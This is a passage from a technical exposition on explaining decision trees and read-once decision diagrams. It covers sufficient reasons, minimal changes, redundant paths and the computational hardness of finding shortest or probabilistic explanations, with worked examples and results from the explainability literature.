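To check whether a set of values is a sufficient reason, the program only needs to determine whether the other answer is still reachable when those values are fixed. It marks each leaf that gives the other answer as "reachable", then works up to the root. If a node tests a feature in the set, the program marks it only if the branch matching the instance's value is marked. It marks any other node if at least one of its branches is marked. The set is a sufficient reason if the root is unmarked.

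In the instance (1,1,1), the values x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 lead from A to C and then to answer 1, so they are a sufficient reason. If we keep only x₁ = 1, both branches are open at C and at D, and a path through them leads to answer 0. That path gives the counterexample (1,0,0).

### Why no path may test a feature twice

All three computations depend on the condition that makes a diagram "free". Theorists also call such diagrams *read-once*.

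For counting, suppose a node tests x₁ and the values of its two children are correct. Half of all instances have x₁ = 0 and go to the 0 child. That child's value is a share of *all* instances, but the calculation requires the share among instances with x₁ = 0. The two shares are equal if no node further down tests x₁, because x₁ then no longer affects the answer. The same holds for the 1 child, so the average of the two values is correct for the node. The leaves' values are correct by definition, so repeating this argument at each node upward shows that the root's value is correct too.

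The methods for the other two questions work because at least one instance follows each path from the root to a leaf. To construct one, we set each feature on the path to the value the path requires and leave all other features as they were. No two tests can conflict, because each feature appears at most once on a path. The new instance differs from the original in exactly the features where the path takes a different branch from the one the original would take. The path to the other answer with the fewest such features therefore gives the smallest change, because any instance with the other answer follows some path to it and must differ from the original in all such features on that path. Likewise, whenever the check of a sufficient reason finds an open path to the other answer, some completion follows that path.

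A diagram with two test nodes shows what goes wrong without the condition:

| Node | Feature tested | If 0 | If 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (root) | x₁ | answer 0 | go to Q |
| Q | x₁ | answer 1 | answer 0 |

The diagram always answers 0, because an instance would need x₁ = 1 at P and x₁ = 0 at Q to reach answer 1. All three computations get this wrong:

- **Counting:** Q gets the value 1/2 and P gets 1/4. Only two instances exist, so the diagram would have to accept half an instance.
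- **Minimum change:** for x₁ = 1, the result is one flip. But flipping x₁ sends the instance to answer 0 at P.
- **Sufficient reason:** the empty set is a sufficient reason, because the answer never changes. The program rejects it because it finds the impossible path through P and Q.

The program can't simply ignore contradictory paths, because many paths may lead to the same merged node, and a contradiction depends on which of them the instance took. The program would need separate values for different paths to that node, and there can be exponentially many.

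No other repair can work quickly in every case unless P = NP. This follows from a construction in Darwiche and Marquis's *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2002), which compares formats for logical functions by their size and by the questions that programs can answer quickly about them. The construction turns a formula whose clauses must all hold, each of them similar to "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", into a diagram that tests the features of each clause one after another. As soon as one of the clause's alternatives holds, the diagram moves to the first test of the next clause. If none holds, it answers 0. If every clause holds, it answers 1.

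This diagram has at most one test node for each alternative in the formula, and it accepts exactly the instances that satisfy the formula. For the formula "x₁ and not x₁", the construction gives the diagram with nodes P and Q. Deciding whether an unrestricted diagram accepts any instance is therefore NP-complete. For an FBDD, the same question only requires looking for a path to a leaf with answer 1.

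The three questions are hard for the same reason. An exact count of the accepted instances would show whether there are any. So would a program that could tell whether the minimum change needed to get a rejected instance accepted is infinite, since it is infinite only when no instance is accepted. Checking whether the empty set is a sufficient reason means checking whether the model gives every instance the same answer. Darwiche and Marquis examined eight questions about logical functions and found that, unless P = NP, none is tractable for unrestricted diagrams. Six are tractable for FBDDs, and the other two involve comparing two diagrams.

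### Repeated tests that do no harm

Trees for numerical data often break the read-once condition, because they test the same feature against several thresholds. The following tree for loan applications tests age twice:

| Node | Test | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| K (root) | age over 40 | refuse | go to L |
| L | owns a home | go to M | accept |
| M | age over 60 | refuse | accept |

*On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) showed that the check of a sufficient reason still works with repeated tests if every path is *consistent*, meaning that some instance follows it. The tree above meets this condition. For example, applicants aged 41 to 60 without a home follow the path through L and M to a refusal.

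Suppose the tree accepts a 70-year-old who does not own a home. To check whether age alone is a sufficient reason, the program takes the "yes" branch at K and M and both branches at L. Every open path ends in acceptance, so age is enough. For a 50-year-old homeowner, age is not enough, because the path through L and M leads to a refusal. Home ownership alone is not enough either, since the tree refuses anyone aged 40 or under.

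To prove this, suppose the program finds an open path to the other answer. That path is consistent, so every feature outside the proposed reason has some value that passes all the path's tests on it. The features in the reason keep the instance's own values, which also pass. Together, these values form an instance with the other answer.

For 0/1 features this exception adds almost nothing. If a path has already required x₁ = 1, a second test of x₁ either has a 0 branch that contradicts the first test or has only a 1 branch and is pointless. The exception is useful when a feature has at least three possible values, as age does.

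Huang and colleagues generalise the check with a structure they call an *explanation graph*. The program keeps the model's graph but replaces its labels. It labels a leaf 1 if the leaf gives the instance's class, a branch 1 if the instance would take it, and every other leaf and branch 0. To check a reason, the program follows all branches labelled 1, follows branches labelled 0 only where the tested feature is outside the reason, and looks for a leaf labelled 0. The check no longer depends on thresholds, categories or the number of classes. In one of their examples, a tree predicts whether a customer will buy a laptop, a tablet or nothing. It predicts a tablet for a student aged 40 or over with a low income and a poor credit rating, and age and credit rating alone are a sufficient reason for that prediction.

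They tested their programs on ordered diagrams for 11 public datasets and on trees for 34 others. For each instance, the program listed every minimal sufficient reason and every minimal contrastive reason, which requires many such checks. This never took more than a tenth of a second on a laptop. The models were fairly small, with at most 284 nodes in a diagram and a depth of at most six in a tree.

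Not every tree meets the consistency condition. Huang and colleagues point to a tree with inconsistent paths in a published paper on a tool for sorting patients into groups. A program can easily repair such a tree by going down from the root, tracking which values of each feature are still possible, and deleting any branch that leaves a feature with no possible values. This works because only one path leads to each node of a tree. In a diagram with merged nodes, finding the impossible branches can be as hard as deciding whether a formula can be satisfied.

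The exception doesn't extend to the simple rules for minimum change and counting. The lender's tree refuses a 30-year-old who doesn't own a home. The rule for minimum change gives 2 for this applicant, because the path through K, L and M to acceptance departs twice from the applicant's own branches. But both departures concern age, so changing that one feature to a value over 60 would be enough. Counting by averages also fails. It gives M the value 1/2, L 3/4 and K 3/8. But if applicants' ages are spread evenly from 21 to 80 and half of each age group own a home, the tree accepts everyone over 60 and half of those aged 41 to 60, which is half of all applicants.

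In a tree, a program can avoid both mistakes by treating each leaf separately. To find the minimum change, it lists, for each leaf with another answer, the distinct features that would have to change to reach that leaf, then takes the shortest list. Huang and colleagues use such lists to find all the minimal contrastive reasons for a tree's answer in polynomial time. To count instances, the program adds up the share of instances that reach each accepting leaf. This is fast in a tree, which has only as many paths as leaves, but a merged diagram may have exponentially many.

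Another option is to treat "over 40" and "over 60" as separate 0/1 features. The tree is then read-once, but two of the eight instances describe impossible people, who are over 60 and not over 40. The tree accepts three of the eight instances, which gives the misleading 3/8 again. For the 70-year-old without a home, "over 60" is no longer a sufficient reason by itself, because the tree would reject someone "over 60" but "not over 40". Huang and colleagues warn that explanations are only sound if the program handles 0/1 features from the same original feature as a group.

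### Origins in knowledge compilation

These methods come from *knowledge compilation*, a field that studies how to translate a logical formula once, perhaps slowly, into a format that can then answer many questions quickly. Darwiche and Marquis describe a test node as a formula:

(x and f₁) or (not x and f₀)

Here f₁ and f₀ are the functions computed by the two branches. The formula is *deterministic*, meaning the two sides of the "or" can never both be true, so a program can add their shares. It is *decomposable* if the parts joined by "and" have no features in common, which lets the program multiply their shares. The result is ½ × share(f₁) + ½ × share(f₀), the average from the counting method. A diagram is read-once exactly when all its test nodes are decomposable.

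Decomposability matters more than determinism. Darwiche and Marquis found that determinism alone made none of their eight questions tractable, whereas decomposability alone allowed a fast test of whether a formula has a solution. Counting solutions needs both. They wrote that a format for compilation need not be suitable for people to write or interpret, as long as programs can answer questions about it quickly.

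Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, applied this approach to machine learning by translating naive Bayes classifiers into ordered diagrams. These classifiers combine the evidence from separate features into a probability. One example decides whether a patient is pregnant from the results of three tests. The translation is NP-hard, but a program can then count the diagram's accepted instances in linear time. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018), by the same three researchers, extended the approach to checking how classifiers behave. It gave a linear-time method for computing minimum change, which they called *robustness*, on ordered diagrams. Barceló and colleagues later showed that the same proof works for all FBDDs, and therefore for decision trees.

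*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) uses the robustness method to compare two small neural networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 2s. The networks had the same design but started training from different random values. The researchers translated each into a decomposable and deterministic circuit, a more general format than an ordered diagram. The networks were similarly accurate, at 98.18% and 96.93%, but changing the answer on a test image took an average of 4.47 pixel flips for the first and 2.61 for the second. For some test images, flipping just one of the 256 pixels changed the second network's answer.

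## Why the path through a tree is often longer than the reason

A decision tree seems to explain each answer through the list of tests that led to the leaf. In *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trace the view that trees are interpretable back at least to the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 that "on interpretability, trees rate an A+". The values on a path are always a sufficient reason for the answer, because every instance that shares them reaches the same leaf. But the path may also contain features that made no difference, as Marques-Silva and Ignatiev pointed out.

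In the tree for the two-of-three rule, the instance (1,0,1) goes through nodes A, C and E, which test all three features. Yet x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 1 guarantee acceptance whatever x₂ is. The path includes x₂ = 0 only because this tree tests x₂ before x₃. That value counts against acceptance, since the tree would have accepted one test earlier if x₂ had been 1.

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows the same thing in a small tree that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. OSDT, a program that searches for optimal sparse trees, produced the tree. It predicts that a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes will reoffend. The path for this defendant has four tests, which establish that the defendant has at most three priors, has at least two, is 25 or younger, and has no juvenile crimes. Being 25 or younger with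 two or three priors is enough for the prediction, which would be the same if the defendant had juvenile crimes. A defendant who read all four tests might wrongly think that a clean juvenile record had contributed to the bad prediction.

Izza and colleagues call a path *redundant* if we can drop at least one of its features and the rest are still a sufficient reason. In the two-of-three tree, the four paths with three tests are redundant and the two paths with two tests are not. Half of the eight instances follow a redundant path.

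### Rules that force a redundant path on every tree

A better tree does not always remove the redundancy, because for some rules every tree has a redundant path. One such rule is "at least one of m features is 1". Izza and colleagues prove that any tree that computes this rule exactly has a path with m tests for which the value of one feature is a sufficient reason.

The path from the root that always takes the 0 branch must test all m features. If it skipped one, the instance with only 0s, which the rule rejects, would end at the same leaf as the instance in which only the skipped feature is 1, which the rule accepts, and the tree would get one of them wrong. The instance in which only the last feature on this path is 1 goes through the same m tests, takes the 1 branch at the last one and reaches a leaf with answer 1, even though the value of that last feature alone guarantees the answer.

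Suppose a bank flags any payment that shows at least one of ten warning signs. For some payment, the path goes through tests for nine absent signs before it reaches the one that justifies the flag. Testing the signs in another order only changes which payment gets the long path. A chain of ten test nodes is already the smallest possible tree, because the answer depends on all ten signs and any tree must test each of them.

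For m = 2, the tree has two tests and three leaves. Every tree with two useful 0/1 tests and two classes has this form, apart from the labels. One branch of the root ends in a leaf, and the other leads to a second test. One of the second test's two leaves gives the same class as the first leaf. The path to that leaf is redundant because the result of the second test alone determines the class, so redundancy appears as soon as a tree has two tests.

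A tree has no redundant path only if every path is a minimal sufficient reason. This condition is demanding because an instance follows only one path but can have several minimal reasons. Every tree for the two-of-three rule has a redundant path, whatever order it tests the features in. The only minimal reason for (1,1,0) is x₁ = x₂ = 1, and the only one for (1,0,1) is x₁ = x₃ = 1, so a tree without redundant paths would need both as paths. But (1,1,1) matches both, and it can't follow two paths.

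Some rules do meet the condition. To determine whether exactly one of two features is 1, a tree has to test both on every path, and both matter. Similarly, a tree for the rule "an odd number of the n features are 1" has to test all n features on every path, so it has 2ⁿ leaves even though no test is redundant. A smaller example is the rule "if x₁ is 1, answer with x₂; otherwise, answer with x₃". Its tree has four paths with two tests each, and no test is redundant. Izza and colleagues argue that learning programs are extremely unlikely to produce such trees in practice.

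Even a path with no superfluous tests may not be the only explanation. In the last example, the instance (1,1,1) follows the path x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1. But x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1 together also guarantee acceptance, because x₁ only determines which of the two the tree tests. This second minimal reason includes x₃, which the path never tests. A program that searches for reasons therefore has to start either from the features on the path, which keeps the result close to what the tree did, or from the whole instance, which allows it to find every reason.

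### Finding a minimal reason

To shorten a path, a program applies the earlier check of a sufficient reason to one feature after another. It frees each feature, so that it may take any value, and fixes it again if this opens a path to another class. For (1,0,1) in the two-of-three tree, starting with the last test, this gives:

| Feature freed | Does a path to answer 0 open? | Result |
|---|---|---|
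| x₃ | Yes, through A, C and E | keep x₃ |
| x₂ | No | drop x₂ |
| x₁ | Yes, through A and B | keep x₁ |

The program needs only one pass through the features to make the reason minimal. If freeing x₃ opened a path to answer 0 while the other features were still fixed, it would also open one later, when fewer features are fixed. Each check visits a node at most once, so a path with ten features in a tree of 1,000 nodes takes at most 10,000 visits. The method also works on FBDDs, because the check does. The result may not be a shortest reason. Finding a shortest one is NP-hard, which *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) calls a "stark contrast" with finding a minimal one.

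The program can also use the lists mentioned earlier, which give the features that would have to change for the instance to reach each leaf with another class. Here they work as conflict lists, because the instance's values for those features conflict with the path to the leaf. The two-of-three tree has three paths to answer 0:

| Path to answer 0 | Conflicts with (1,0,1) | Conflicts with (1,1,1) |
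|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | x₁ | x₁, x₂ |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 | x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₁, x₃ |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0 | x₃ | x₂, x₃ |

A sufficient reason must block all three paths by fixing at least one of the conflicting features on each. A set that contains at least one member of every list is called a *hitting set*, so the minimal reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict lists. For (1,0,1), the first and third lists force x₁ and x₃ into the reason, and these two features also hit the second list. For (1,1,1), any two features hit all the lists but no single feature does, which gives the three minimal reasons found earlier.

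Izza and colleagues also translate the search into *Horn clauses*, which are logical rules such as "if a and b, then c". One set of variables records which features are free, and another records which nodes are blocked, meaning that no open path leads from them to another class. The rules state that:

- the root is blocked
- if a node is blocked, so is the next node on the instance's own branch
- if a node is blocked and its feature is free, the nodes on its other branches are blocked too
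- a leaf with another class cannot be blocked

A solver then frees features until it can free no more without breaking a rule. Programs can decide in linear time whether a set of Horn clauses is consistent, so this method is also fast. It beat the direct search on 44 of 62 trees from one learning program and 41 of 62 from another. It also lets users add Horn rules about which instances are possible. For example, if a program treats age thresholds as separate features, a bank could add the rule "if over 60, then over 40" to exclude impossible applicants.

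### Few minimal changes, many minimal reasons

The conflict lists show how to change the answer as well as how to guarantee it. A *minimal change*, also called a minimal contrastive reason, is a set of flips that changes the answer but stops working if we leave out any flip. To find all the minimal changes, the program only has to delete every list that contains another list. For (1,0,1), this removes the second list and leaves two minimal changes, flipping x₁ and flipping x₃.

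Huang and colleagues prove that, for any instance, a tree has at most one minimal change for each path to another class. A tree with 1,000 leaves therefore has fewer than 1,000 minimal changes per instance.

Minimal reasons and minimal changes determine each other in every kind of model. A set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when changing the features outside it cannot change the answer, so it must contain at least one feature from every minimal change. The minimal reasons are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the minimal changes, and the minimal changes are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal reasons. Huang and colleagues trace this duality to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults.

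The duality doesn't mean that there are equally many of each. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues proved in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) that an instance can have exponentially many minimal reasons in a tree, even if we count only the shortest ones. For example, suppose a tree for screening applicants has 20 main checks, each with its own backup check, and one final check. The tree goes through the main checks in order. If an applicant fails one, the backup for that check decides the case. If an applicant passes all the main checks, the final check decides.

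For an applicant who would pass all 41 checks, there are 21 minimal changes: failing the final check, or failing one of the 20 main checks together with its backup. A minimal reason must contain the final check and one check from each of the 20 pairs, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 minimal reasons, each with 21 features. The applicant's path, which consists of the main checks and the final check, is one of them. None of its checks is superfluous, but it has no special status among the minimal reasons except that the tree followed it.

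Large numbers of reasons also occur in trees learned from real data. Audemard and colleagues trained trees of unlimited depth on 90 datasets, then counted the minimal reasons and minimal changes for up to 100 instances per tree. The table gives median counts for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Average nodes per tree | Minimal reasons | Minimal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| compas (reoffending) | 1,230 | 16 | 13 |
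| recidivism | 13,829 | 10,387 | 54 |
| spambase (spam email) | 536 | 15,712 | 50 |
| mnist38 (handwritten 3s and 8s) | 507 | 14,849,376 | 62 |
| lending loan | 2,610 | 459 trillion | 157 |

Many of the 459 trillion reasons in the lending example probably differ only in which thresholds they mention. The learning program turned numbers such as income into many yes/no thresholds, so the lending trees use 1,131 features on average. Related thresholds are counted as independent, which Huang and colleagues warn against. This is less of a problem for images, where each feature is a separate pixel. One handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 minimal reasons, and some of them had few pixels in common.

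A letter that gives an applicant "the reason" for a refusal may therefore contain one of a vast number of equally valid reasons, depending on the order in which the program tried to drop the features. Two lenders with the same tree could honestly give the same applicant very different reasons. A lender could also try to drop the most embarrassing features first, so that they stayed in the reason only if they could not be left out.

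A program can report which features appear in every reason and which appear in at least one, instead of choosing a single reason. Audemard and colleagues call these *necessary* and *relevant* features. Both lists are quick to compute for a tree, because a feature is necessary if flipping it alone is a minimal change, and relevant if it appears in any minimal change. In the screening example, only the final check is necessary, but all 41 checks are relevant. For the spam trees, instances had a median of 9 necessary features and 68 relevant ones. The lists show how much choice there is among reasons, but a list of 68 features does not explain a decision well.

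The minimal changes may be more useful to a refused applicant. There are few enough for a program to list them all, and each is usually short, with a median of three features in the lending trees. But the full list can still be long for a person to read, with a median of 157 changes.

### How common redundant paths are

Izza and colleagues measured redundancy in trees from two learning programs on public benchmark datasets. The first, Interpretable AI (IAI), is designed to produce interpretable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of six. The second, Incremental Tree Induction (ITI), had no depth limit but pruned its trees. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees were redundant. These paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of feature space, the set of all possible instances.

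The 2022 article contains a mistake in its detailed results. Its table for ITI repeats the IAI table row for row, which can't be right, because the averages in the text differ. The 2020 preprint has separate figures for ITI. They give an average of 48% redundant paths over the 30 datasets shown, close to the 46.9% for the full collection. Both versions report the same overall averages, although the preprint describes 80 datasets and the article 67, so the averages may come from the earlier collection. These are some of the preprint's figures:

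| Dataset | IAI: paths | IAI: redundant | IAI: space covered | ITI: paths | ITI: redundant | ITI: space covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (incomes) | 42 | 33% | 25% | 255 | 75% | 91% |
| car (car ratings) | 22 | 86% | 89% | 29 | 65% | 41% |
| lending (loans) | 23 | 73% | 80% | 254 | 69% | 80% |
| letter (printed letters) | 64 | 1% | 0% | 2,429 | 6% | 7% |
| spambase (spam email) | 32 | 37% | 12% | 72 | 76% | 98% |

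The results vary widely between datasets, and the tree with the most paths has almost no redundancy. On average, paths without redundancy cover about 80% of feature space in the IAI trees and 62% in the ITI trees. Izza and colleagues write that the trees cannot give a succinct explanation for the "vast majority" of instances, which fits the worst cases, such as the ITI tree for spam, but not these averages. The percentages weight every combination of feature values equally, including combinations that no real applicant has, so the share of real people with redundant paths could be higher or lower.

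How much a redundant path can shrink depends on the depth of the tree. In the IAI trees, no path has more than six tests, and a redundant one usually contains only one or two superfluous features. Redundant paths in the deep ITI trees contain far more. In a tree for diagnosing thyroid disease, one path has 40 tests, but its minimal reasons have only five or six features. Comparing tests with features exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a deep tree may test the same feature repeatedly. For example, one path in the ITI tree for incomes has 16 tests, although the dataset has only 12 features.

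Searching for the best possible tree does not remove the problem. In four published trees from OSDT and its successor GOSDT, between 55% and 75% of the paths included at least one test that the prediction did not need. One of these trees predicts the result of a game of tic-tac-toe from five of the squares. One of its paths tests all five, but an x in both the top-right and bottom-right corners is enough for the prediction, so the other three squares are irrelevant.

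Izza and colleagues also list 24 example trees from textbooks and papers, and every one has at least one redundant path. The list isn't a random sample, and eight of the trees have only two tests, which makes redundancy hard to avoid.

Removing the superfluous features took an average of 0.06 seconds for an IAI tree and 0.29 seconds for an ITI tree on a laptop, while training an IAI tree took 70 seconds on average.

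### What a redundant path is still good for

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having succinct explanations. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, goes further and questions the practical value of research on learning optimal interpretable models, because these models still need a program to explain them.

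The conclusion depends on equating interpretability with succinctness. Anyone can still read a path with redundant tests, and it correctly describes what the model computed, because the model did run those tests. In Lipton's terms, redundancy doesn't make a tree less simulatable.

*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) separates the logic that a tree encodes from the procedure for evaluating it. The path is part of the procedure, while the minimal reasons depend only on the logic. For example, another tree for the two-of-three rule could test x₃ right after finding x₁ = 1. It would accept (1,0,1) after two tests instead of three, but the minimal reason would stay the same. An engineer who wants to know why a program took a certain branch needs the path. An applicant who wants to know which facts settled the decision has little use for the order of the tests and may be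 misled by it, as in the case of the defendant with no juvenile crimes. Izza and colleagues describe a similar worry in medicine, that unnecessary findings in an explanation distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

But a path is easier to check than a minimal reason. A reader can confirm a path by following its tests from the root to the leaf. To confirm that x₁ and x₃ are enough for (1,0,1), the reader has to check that their values conflict with all three paths that lead to the answer 0. A large tree may have hundreds of such paths, so the reader will probably have to trust a program to check the minimal reason.

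## Shortest and nearly sufficient reasons in trees are hard to find

A program can trim a tree's path to a minimal sufficient reason in one pass through the features, but trimming in a different order might give a much shorter reason. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the shortest one is NP-hard even for a single decision tree. Deciding whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists is NP-complete. This problem is in NP because a program can check a proposed reason in one pass over the tree.

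### Dominating sets inside a tree

The proof translates a known hard problem about graphs, whose vertices are joined by arrows, into a question about a tree. A set of vertices is *dominating* if every vertex outside the set has an arrow to it from a vertex inside the set. Deciding whether a graph has a dominating set of at most k vertices is NP-complete, even for graphs without cycles, where following the arrows never leads back to the start. We can number the vertices of such a graph so that every arrow goes from a lower number to a higher one.

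In the directed graph with five vertices and the arrows 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 3→4 and 3→5, vertex 1 has no incoming arrow, so every dominating set must contain it. No single vertex is enough, but vertices 1 and 3 together are, because vertex 1 has an arrow to vertex 2, and vertex 3 has arrows to vertices 4 and 5.

The tree for this graph has one feature per vertex. Its spine tests the features from the highest-numbered to the lowest and accepts if all of them are 1. If a feature on the spine is 0, the instance moves into a side tree, which accepts if at least one vertex with an arrow into that feature's vertex has the value 1.

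| Spine test | If 1 | If 0, the side tree accepts when | Conflict list |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₅ | go to x₄ | x₃ = 1 | x₃, x₅ |
| x₄ | go to x₃ | x₃ = 1 or x₂ = 1 | x₂, x₃, x₄ |
| x₃ | go to x₂ | x₁ = 1 | x₁, x₃ |
| x₂ | go to x₁ | x₁ = 1 | x₁, x₂ |
| x₁ | accept | never | x₁ |

The tree has ten test nodes, one for each vertex and one for each arrow. Such a tree takes little time to write down, even for a large graph. No path tests a feature twice, because when an instance leaves the spine at some vertex, the spine has tested only that vertex and higher ones, and the side tree tests only lower ones. This is why the proof needs graphs without cycles.

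The instance to explain is (1,1,1,1,1), which the tree accepts at the end of the spine. Each path to answer 0 leaves the spine at one vertex and then has a 0 at every vertex with an arrow into that one. The last column of the table lists the features on which the instance conflicts with each path. As before, a set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when it contains a feature from every conflict list. Here, every vertex must either be in the set or have an arrow into it from a vertex in the set, which is the definition of a dominating set. The shortest sufficient reason is therefore x₁ and x₃. A fast program for finding shortest reasons would also find smallest dominating sets quickly.

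The example also shows how trimming can miss the shortest reason. If the program frees x₃ first, the other four features are still a sufficient reason. It can then free only x₄, which leaves x₁, x₂ and x₅. This reason is minimal, but it has three features instead of two.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose vertex 1 has an arrow to vertex 2, which has arrows to 100 others. The corresponding tree has 102 features and 203 test nodes. Vertices 1 and 2 form a dominating set, so the shortest reason has two features. A program that frees x₂ first cannot then free the features for the 100 other vertices, so its minimal reason has 101 features.

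A program can use the conflict lists to limit such bad luck by repeatedly picking the feature that appears in the most lists not yet covered. By a standard result on hitting sets, the reason it finds is at most 1 + ln m times as long as the shortest, where m is the number of lists. For a tree with 1,000 leaves, that is less than eight times. In the example with 102 features, this method picks x₂ and then x₁, which together form a shortest reason.

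### Reasons that hold for most completions

Even the shortest sufficient reason may be too long for a person to use. One remedy is to accept a nearly sufficient reason, which fixes the answer for at least a share δ of the completions. A program can check such a reason on a tree quickly, because it only has to count completions. But the weaker requirement makes the search harder. Marcelo Arenas and three colleagues showed in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that even a minimal nearly sufficient reason is hard to find.

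Trimming works for exact reasons because an insufficient set of features never has a sufficient subset. But shares can fall when the program frees one feature and rise again when it frees another.

One example of the problem is a rule with three features that outputs 1 unless exactly two of them are 1. The next table compares it with the two-of-three rule on the instance (1,1,1), for which both rules output 1.

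| Values kept from (1,1,1) | Two-of-three rule: share accepted | "Not exactly two" rule: share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| any one | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| any two | 1 | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

Suppose δ is 5/8. For the second rule, all three values together are a nearly sufficient reason, since their share is 1. Freeing any one of them reduces the share to 1/2, so a program that drops features one at a time stops immediately and returns the full instance. But the empty set has a share of 5/8, so it is also a nearly sufficient reason, and the only minimal one.

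A program could look further ahead by freeing two or three features at once, but the number of combinations grows exponentially. Arenas and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method can find a minimal nearly sufficient reason for every tree and every δ, unless P = NP. Their proof uses a problem about clauses with two parts, such as "x₁ or not x₂". Some variables have fixed values and coin flips determine the rest. If neither variable in a clause is fixed, the clause is true with probability 3/4. Fixing one variable raises this to 1 if it makes its part true, and lowers it to 1/2 if it makes its part false. The same variable can help some clauses and harm others, so whether freeing it helps depends on which others are freed too.

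Given a set of clauses with some variables fixed, it is NP-hard to decide whether freeing some of those variables would keep the expected number of true clauses at least as high. Arenas and colleagues turn the clauses into a decision tree in which the share of completions accepted equals the expected share of true clauses. They then use a longer construction to show that a fast algorithm for finding minimal nearly sufficient reasons would also solve this problem.

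This proof depends on choosing δ to suit the tree. The paper leaves open whether the problem is still hard when δ is a fixed number such as 0.9. Finding a *shortest* nearly sufficient reason, however, is hard for every fixed δ greater than 0 and at most 1. The proof places copies of a tree T inside a larger tree in which a random instance reaches a copy with probability close to δ. A chain of tests that works like a binary number sets this probability. In a chain of five tests, the 1-branches receive 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 of the 32 instances. To approximate two fifths, the chain accepts on the second and third 1-branches, which gives 12 of 32, the largest share that does not exceed two fifths.

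They choose the instance so that fixing the chain's features can't raise the share. Apart from a tiny correction for rounding, the larger tree then reaches the share δ only if T accepts every completion. So the larger tree has a nearly sufficient reason with k features if and only if T has an exact one with k features, and finding those is known to be hard.

All these results assume that features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Real features often violate this assumption, but allowing arbitrary distributions doesn't make the problem easier, because a method that handles them all must also handle this one.

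An easier goal is to find a reason from which no *single* feature can be dropped, as in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2024). Trimming finds such a reason quickly on a tree, but the reason need not be short. For the "not exactly two" rule, the full instance qualifies.

### Two kinds of tree that stay easy

Arenas and colleagues found two restrictions on trees that make the search fast. The first limits the tree's **split number**, which is the largest number of features tested both inside and outside any single subtree. A tree that tests every feature only once, such as the chain of ten warning signs, has split number 0. The two-of-three tree has split number 2, because both subtrees under the root test x₂ and x₃.

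If the split number is at most some constant c, a program can find a shortest nearly sufficient reason in polynomial time by working up from the leaves. For each node, it considers every possible number of features to keep and every choice of which shared features to keep, and stores the highest share each combination can achieve in the subtree. There are at most 2ᶜ choices of shared features, or 32 if c is 5. At a node whose feature is open, the program averages the shares from the two branches and tries every way of dividing the remaining features between them. At a node whose feature it keeps, it follows the instance's own branch.

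The method works because the two subtrees below a node affect each other only through the features they share. It becomes slow when many branches reuse the same features, such as when a lender's tree tests income and debt thresholds throughout.

The second restriction is that the tree must be **monotone**, meaning that changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from 1 to 0. The two-of-three rule is monotone, but the "not exactly two" rule isn't. For monotone trees, removing one feature at a time finds a minimal nearly sufficient reason, as long as the program counts completions at each step. Suppose the tree accepts the instance and some smaller set of its 1s reaches the share δ. Because the tree is monotone, adding back another of the instance's 1s can't reduce the share. Every set of 1s between the smaller one and the current one therefore also reaches δ, so the program can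 get to the smaller set by removing one 1 at a time. The 0s in an accepted instance never help reach δ, so the program can remove them first. For rejected instances, the same argument holds with 0s and 1s swapped. The method also works for monotone FBDDs, because counting completions is fast on them.

The hardness proof for shortest exact reasons uses trees that need not be monotone, contrary to a remark by Arenas and colleagues, so it does not show that those reasons stay hard to find in monotone trees. For example, the tree for the five-vertex graph accepts (0,0,1,1,0), because x₅ is 0 and its side tree tests x₃, which is 1. If x₅ changes to 1, the instance continues down the spine to x₂ and enters the side tree there, which rejects it because x₁ is 0.

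Shortest exact reasons are easy to find in monotone trees. If a monotone tree accepts an instance, a set of its 1s is a sufficient reason exactly when the tree still accepts with every other feature set to 0, since that is the worst completion. Finding a shortest reason therefore means finding an accepted instance that keeps as few of the original 1s as possible and adds none. This is the minimum-cardinality explanation in Audemard and colleagues' list, and computing it is tractable for trees. The paper leaves open the complexity of finding shortest reasons in monotone trees for δ below 1.

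### Why approximation does not help

When an exact optimum is hard to find, a near-optimum is often good enough. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, ruled this out for nearly sufficient reasons under a standard kind of assumption. For every ε above 0, no polynomial-time method can take a tree with n features and an instance and tell apart these two cases:

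- some set of at most n^ε features fixes the answer for a share of at least 1 − ε of completions
- no set of fewer than n − n^ε features fixes the answer for even a share ε of completions

For example, let ε = 1/4 and n = 10,000. In the first case, ten features are enough to fix the answer for three quarters of the completions. In the second, fixing it for even a quarter of the completions takes at least 9,990 features. A program that could find reasons anywhere near the shortest length, or anywhere near the requested share, could distinguish the two cases.

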